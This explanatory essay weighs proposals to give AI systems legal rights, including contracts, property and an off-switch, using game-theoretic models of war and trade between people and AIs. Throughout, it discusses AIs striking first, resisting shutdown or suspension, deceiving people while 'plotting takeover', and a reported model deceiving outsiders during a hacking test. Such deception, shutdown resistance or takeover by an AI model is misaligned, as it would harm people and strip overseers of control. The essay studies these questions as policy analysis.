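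Trust is another problem. People lose whatever this protection gives the AIs, so a government will be tempted to withdraw it, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to strike first. Māori had a similar problem after the Treaty of Waitangi, which only the other side's authorities could enforce.

### How trade changes the result

Salib and Goldstein propose small, ordinary contracts with AIs instead of a contract not to fight, which would be worthless because the winner of a fight would leave no court in which to sue. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes.

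Without a court, even a small exchange tempts both sides to cheat. In the paper's example, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If the victim can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful strike. But the two sides can trade again and again, whereas a strike ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, and the game becomes:

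| | People strike | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs strike** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if the other trades, but still does best by striking if the other strikes. Peace and war are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein think people should grant AIs rights before AIs are dangerous, because giving up some of the profit from a weak system would show that people mean to cooperate.

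These numbers also determine how much trust peace requires. Suppose each side chooses once between striking and trading permanently, and that lasting trade is worth *V* to each. Trading is the better choice only if the probability that the other side also trades is above 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

| Exchanges | Value of trade to each side | How likely the other side must be to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
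| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

With 1,667 exchanges, a very small doubt is enough to restart the war. The prospect of much more trade makes the peace far more stable.

The model also favors trade by assuming that an attacker forfeits everything it has earned from trade so far. A real attacker would probably keep most of it, so the choice is between 5,000 now and the value of future trade. If the relationship has a constant chance of ending after each exchange, future trade is worth more than 5,000 only if that chance is below 0.06 percent. Above that, no number of exchanges is enough to make trade the better choice. Lenders in the Russian Empire faced much the same calculation when they decided whether to forgive a debt. For two sides that trade thousands of times a day, the chance could easily be below 0.06 percent, unless one of them expects the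 other to become overwhelmingly strong.

Contracts would be useless to an AI whose earnings anyone could take, so Salib and Goldstein would also let AIs own property and sue people who deliberately damage them. They cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal.

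Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, or give them broad privacy rights, and they take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. AIs would also have duties, such as keeping records of how they use computing power and staying out of the weapons market. Once an AI has money, a court can fine it. Salib and Goldstein would base the fine on how far an offence helped the AI gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

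### Does growing AI power break the bargain?

Goldstein is less hopeful in his separate paper on whether AI and humanity will go to war. He applies Fearon's account of failed bargaining to people and AIs and identifies three reasons they might not reach a deal.

Humans and AIs may disagree about who would win a war. AI abilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and AIs might interpret the same evidence differently from people. The balance of power would also keep changing, because AI abilities grow with data and computing power and sometimes improve suddenly. Human enemies often limit a war by sparing each other's cities or stopping at a border, but AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would lack matching limits.

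The second problem is the most serious for the rights proposal. Salib and Goldstein agree that growing AI power would undermine a bare right not to be switched off, but argue that trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. Trade makes people richer only if total wealth grows faster than their share of it shrinks.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources. People who attack now have a 70 percent chance of winning, and the war destroys 20 units, so they can expect 56 on average. If they wait, the AIs will become strong enough to demand 90 percent of everything. Trade would then have to increase the total to more than 560 for people to do better by waiting, and they would still have to trust the AIs to leave them their tenth. Growth on that scale is possible if AI speeds up science enough, but a government would have to choose to wait before knowing whether it would happen.

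Goldstein's analysis is a stronger objection to granting AI systems rights alone than to the joint proposal, which would also limit their self-improvement and privacy. Those limits serve the same purposes as his own recommendations, which are to measure AI abilities better and cap their growth. But companies now release stronger models within months of one another, so the balance of power would keep shifting even if no AI improved itself. A cap would therefore have to bind developers too, which is much of what supporters of a pause want. A government that could enforce such limits on a powerful AI would also already have much of the control that the theory assumes it lacks.

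He also suggests giving AIs territory, citizenship in existing countries or a democratic state of their own. These measures would go much further than a right to sign contracts and would be much harder to undo.

### The case for giving AIs freedom

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and future of AI, makes a broader case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He considers AI agents that have their own goals and openly ask for autonomy. The safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris advocate one response, a research programme called AI control, which aims to stop such agents from escaping or disabling safeguards even if their goals are bad. Barnett suggests giving the agents the autonomy they ask for and, over time, many of the rights of human adults, including ownership of themselves.

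He admits that rewarding signs of misalignment with legal rights looks risky. But an agent with a lawful way to get what it wants has less to gain from deceiving people. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes this point more strongly, predicting that AIs without rights will pretend to share human values while they "quietly plot the takeover". The paper proposes giving AIs the right to alter themselves and protecting them from any interference they have not agreed to. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to alter themselves, because rapid self-improvement could destroy the balance on which peace depends.

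AI systems may deceive people for reasons other than a wish for freedom. In the British test of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 deceived outsiders while trying to finish a hacking exercise, and having a bank account probably would not have changed that. A right to refuse interference could also prevent developers from finding and correcting such faults.

Like Hanson's optimism, Barnett's proposal depends on AI developing gradually, with power spread among many separate systems.

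### When people have nothing to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something useful to offer AIs. Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to offer long after AIs do every job better than they do, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, which is $500 of her time. An accountant would take an hour but charge only $300, so the lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and use its computing time for something more valuable.

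The argument from comparative advantage fails if people use up whatever the AI is short of. If a technician saves an AI computing time worth 50, but the energy that supports the technician would be worth 80 to the AI, it gains by taking the energy. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy might let people "starve in the dark". Comparative advantage explains why two parties would trade if neither can rob the other, but it does not show that a much stronger party would rather trade than rob. The skill of Mexico's dye producers protected them only until chemists found a substitute.

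Salib and Goldstein suggest banning AIs from improving at some of the tasks people still do best, which would make those services more expensive for everyone. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This might deter an AI, but the system's owners would have to protect it from accidents, terrorists and hostile governments for as long as it existed.

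### Copies, unstable goals and rights that stay

Unlike a person, an AI model can be copied, which makes it hard to decide who should be liable for a broken contract. If a million copies can each own property, a court could fine the copy that broke the contract while others with the same goals kept the profits. If the court instead treated all the copies as one owner, it would punish copies that had done nothing. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems. *Personhood for digital minds is good* favours letting AIs take part in markets but not elections, because nobody knows how to stop copied minds from multiplying their votes.

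Current systems may also lack the stable goals that the game requires. Mythos 5 misbehaved in some but not most runs of the hacking exercise, and its statements about right and wrong poorly predicted its actions. It is hard to say what such a system would want from a contract. Salib and Goldstein do not propose rights for systems that cannot use them well. They compare these systems to children, who can cancel most contracts they sign, and cite a customer who talked a shop's chatbot into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order.

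However, they want AIs to have rights by the time the AIs become moderately powerful, and they admit that people may not recognise when that happens. They would rather act too early than too late. The one good argument they see against this is that society might be unable to take the rights back. They reply that people would want to take them back only after AIs had done something frightening, and would then unite. This is plausible if an AI attack fails, but less convincing if humans lose control slowly, because many businesses would come to depend on AI partners and defend those partners' rights.

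Giving AIs rights could also postpone a war until people were sure to lose it. Salib and Goldstein answer that delay is no worse, because in their model an AI of moderate power would attack almost at once if it had no rights. That answer depends on war being nearly certain without rights. If the chance of an attack without rights were 10 percent, and people would lose half the time, the risk of defeat would be 5 percent. If rights lowered the chance of an attack to 6 percent but let the AIs become powerful enough to be sure of winning, the risk of defeat would rise to 6 percent.

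### The "rights monster"

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre (2026) reject nearly all such rights in *The Rights Monster*. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They examine the two ways the law recognises persons. Human beings are natural persons, who have rights from birth. Companies are juristic persons, to which the law gives some of the same rights for practical reasons.

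Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires a single, lasting consciousness that can feel happiness and suffering. They think the design of current AI makes consciousness unlikely. They also argue that even if some systems were conscious, a swarm of copies would not be the kind of lasting individual that human rights protect.

Hoel and Aguirre's objection to juristic personhood applies directly to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which uses companies as its model. Hoel and Aguirre believe that almost any right would help AIs obtain further rights until people lost control. Unlike companies, AIs can argue their own case and easily seem human. Hoel adds, in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), that AIs with the vote could soon outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

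An AI might get a company's rights without any law that called it a person. According to Hoel and Aguirre, Delaware is exploring a form of company that an AI agent could run by itself. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed "non-human corporations" in June. American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI running one could too. This would defeat much of the purpose of the state laws that deny AI personhood.

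Companies can also use talk of AI rights to protect themselves. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes how the mother of a dead 14-year-old sued Character.AI over his conversations with its chatbot. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground.

Because of these worries, *The Rights Monster* recommends that a human control every AI system. It also recommends that owners register their systems and that courts be able to read how a system reached its decisions, so that nobody can use a system to avoid liability. Finally, it recommends that developers build AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying AI rights does not wrong it.

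Registration and readable decisions would be useful whatever one thinks of AI rights. The last recommendation is harder to carry out. Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that experiments alone cannot settle whether a system is conscious. If they are right, nobody could verify that a design had avoided consciousness.

The claim that one right leads to the rest has mixed support. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, as Hoel says. But Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies, which have kept their contract rights without being able to vote. The two papers also start from different situations. Hoel and Aguirre want to keep people in control, while Salib and Goldstein ask what to do if a powerful system is already slipping out of control. A legal duty to control such a system would not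 provide a way to do it.

### Permissions that people can suspend

The law can give AI systems some rights without giving them full rights. *Legal personhood for models* describes legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that can differ from one kind of person to another. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses giving AI systems that might be persons a status like that of animals. In California, for example, someone can go to prison for wrongly killing a dog, but the law does not treat this as murder. Schwitzgebel warns that giving such AI systems full liberty without close monitoring would substantially increase the risk to human existence.

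The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio fears that legal rights for AI would stop people from shutting down a dangerous system, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Dark Side of AI Rights* (2026). In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon reply that American law could recognise an AI as a person and still require an off-switch. Courts already weigh one person's rights against another's safety. Permanent deletion might violate an AI's right to exist, but a suspension that preserved the system and its memory would usually be lawful, as long as regular safety reviews decided whether to continue the suspension. Alexander and Simon neither support nor oppose building such systems, and call their proposal a "plan B" for a world that has not banned them.

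This removes much of the conflict between rights and safety, but only if the system has not already copied itself out of reach. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a shutdown counts as a strike. An AI with urgent goals might resist an indefinite suspension almost as strongly as deletion, so the review would need a fixed date and a real chance of release.

Others would make rights depend on conduct. *Beyond Control* proposes legal status for systems that pass an assessment of their behaviour. Salib and Goldstein would let courts bar an AI from some kinds of business after an offence, much as a dishonest lawyer can lose a licence.

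Together these ideas suggest granting permissions in stages. A regulator could first let an AI agent manage a small budget under a named human supervisor, and raise the limit after a long record of good conduct. A serious breach would suspend the permission automatically, and a new model would have to start again. The record may be unreliable, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, but unannounced inspections of ordinary work would help. An AI also has less reason to trust permissions that officials can easily withdraw, so this approach gives up some of the reassurance that Salib and Goldstein wanted rights to provide.

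### What the two sides use as evidence

No direct evidence yet exists for comparing restriction of advanced AI with accommodation. No government has given such systems enforceable rights and observed how they behave, and nobody knows whether existing restrictions would still constrain a much more capable system.

Supporters of accommodation rely on game theory and on evidence from trade between people. Salib and Goldstein cite Saumitra Jha's work on former Indian Ocean ports and an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a 1999 review in which studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. All these traders were human and could expect their partners to want roughly what people want. Even among people the effect is limited, since Britain and Germany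 were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

*Beyond Control* goes much further and claims that every attempt to subjugate intelligent beings permanently has failed. But some systems of slavery lasted for centuries, so they were effectively permanent for the people who lived and died in them.

Opponents of AI rights cite the growth of corporate rights, the ease of copying software, and cases in which models evaded restrictions. These cases show that human control is imperfect, but not whether rights would weaken it further or give a capable system a reason to accept it.

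If Delaware goes ahead, an AI-run company could provide some evidence about fraud, liability and political spending. It would provide little evidence about war and peace, because people can still shut down today's systems whether or not those systems have rights.
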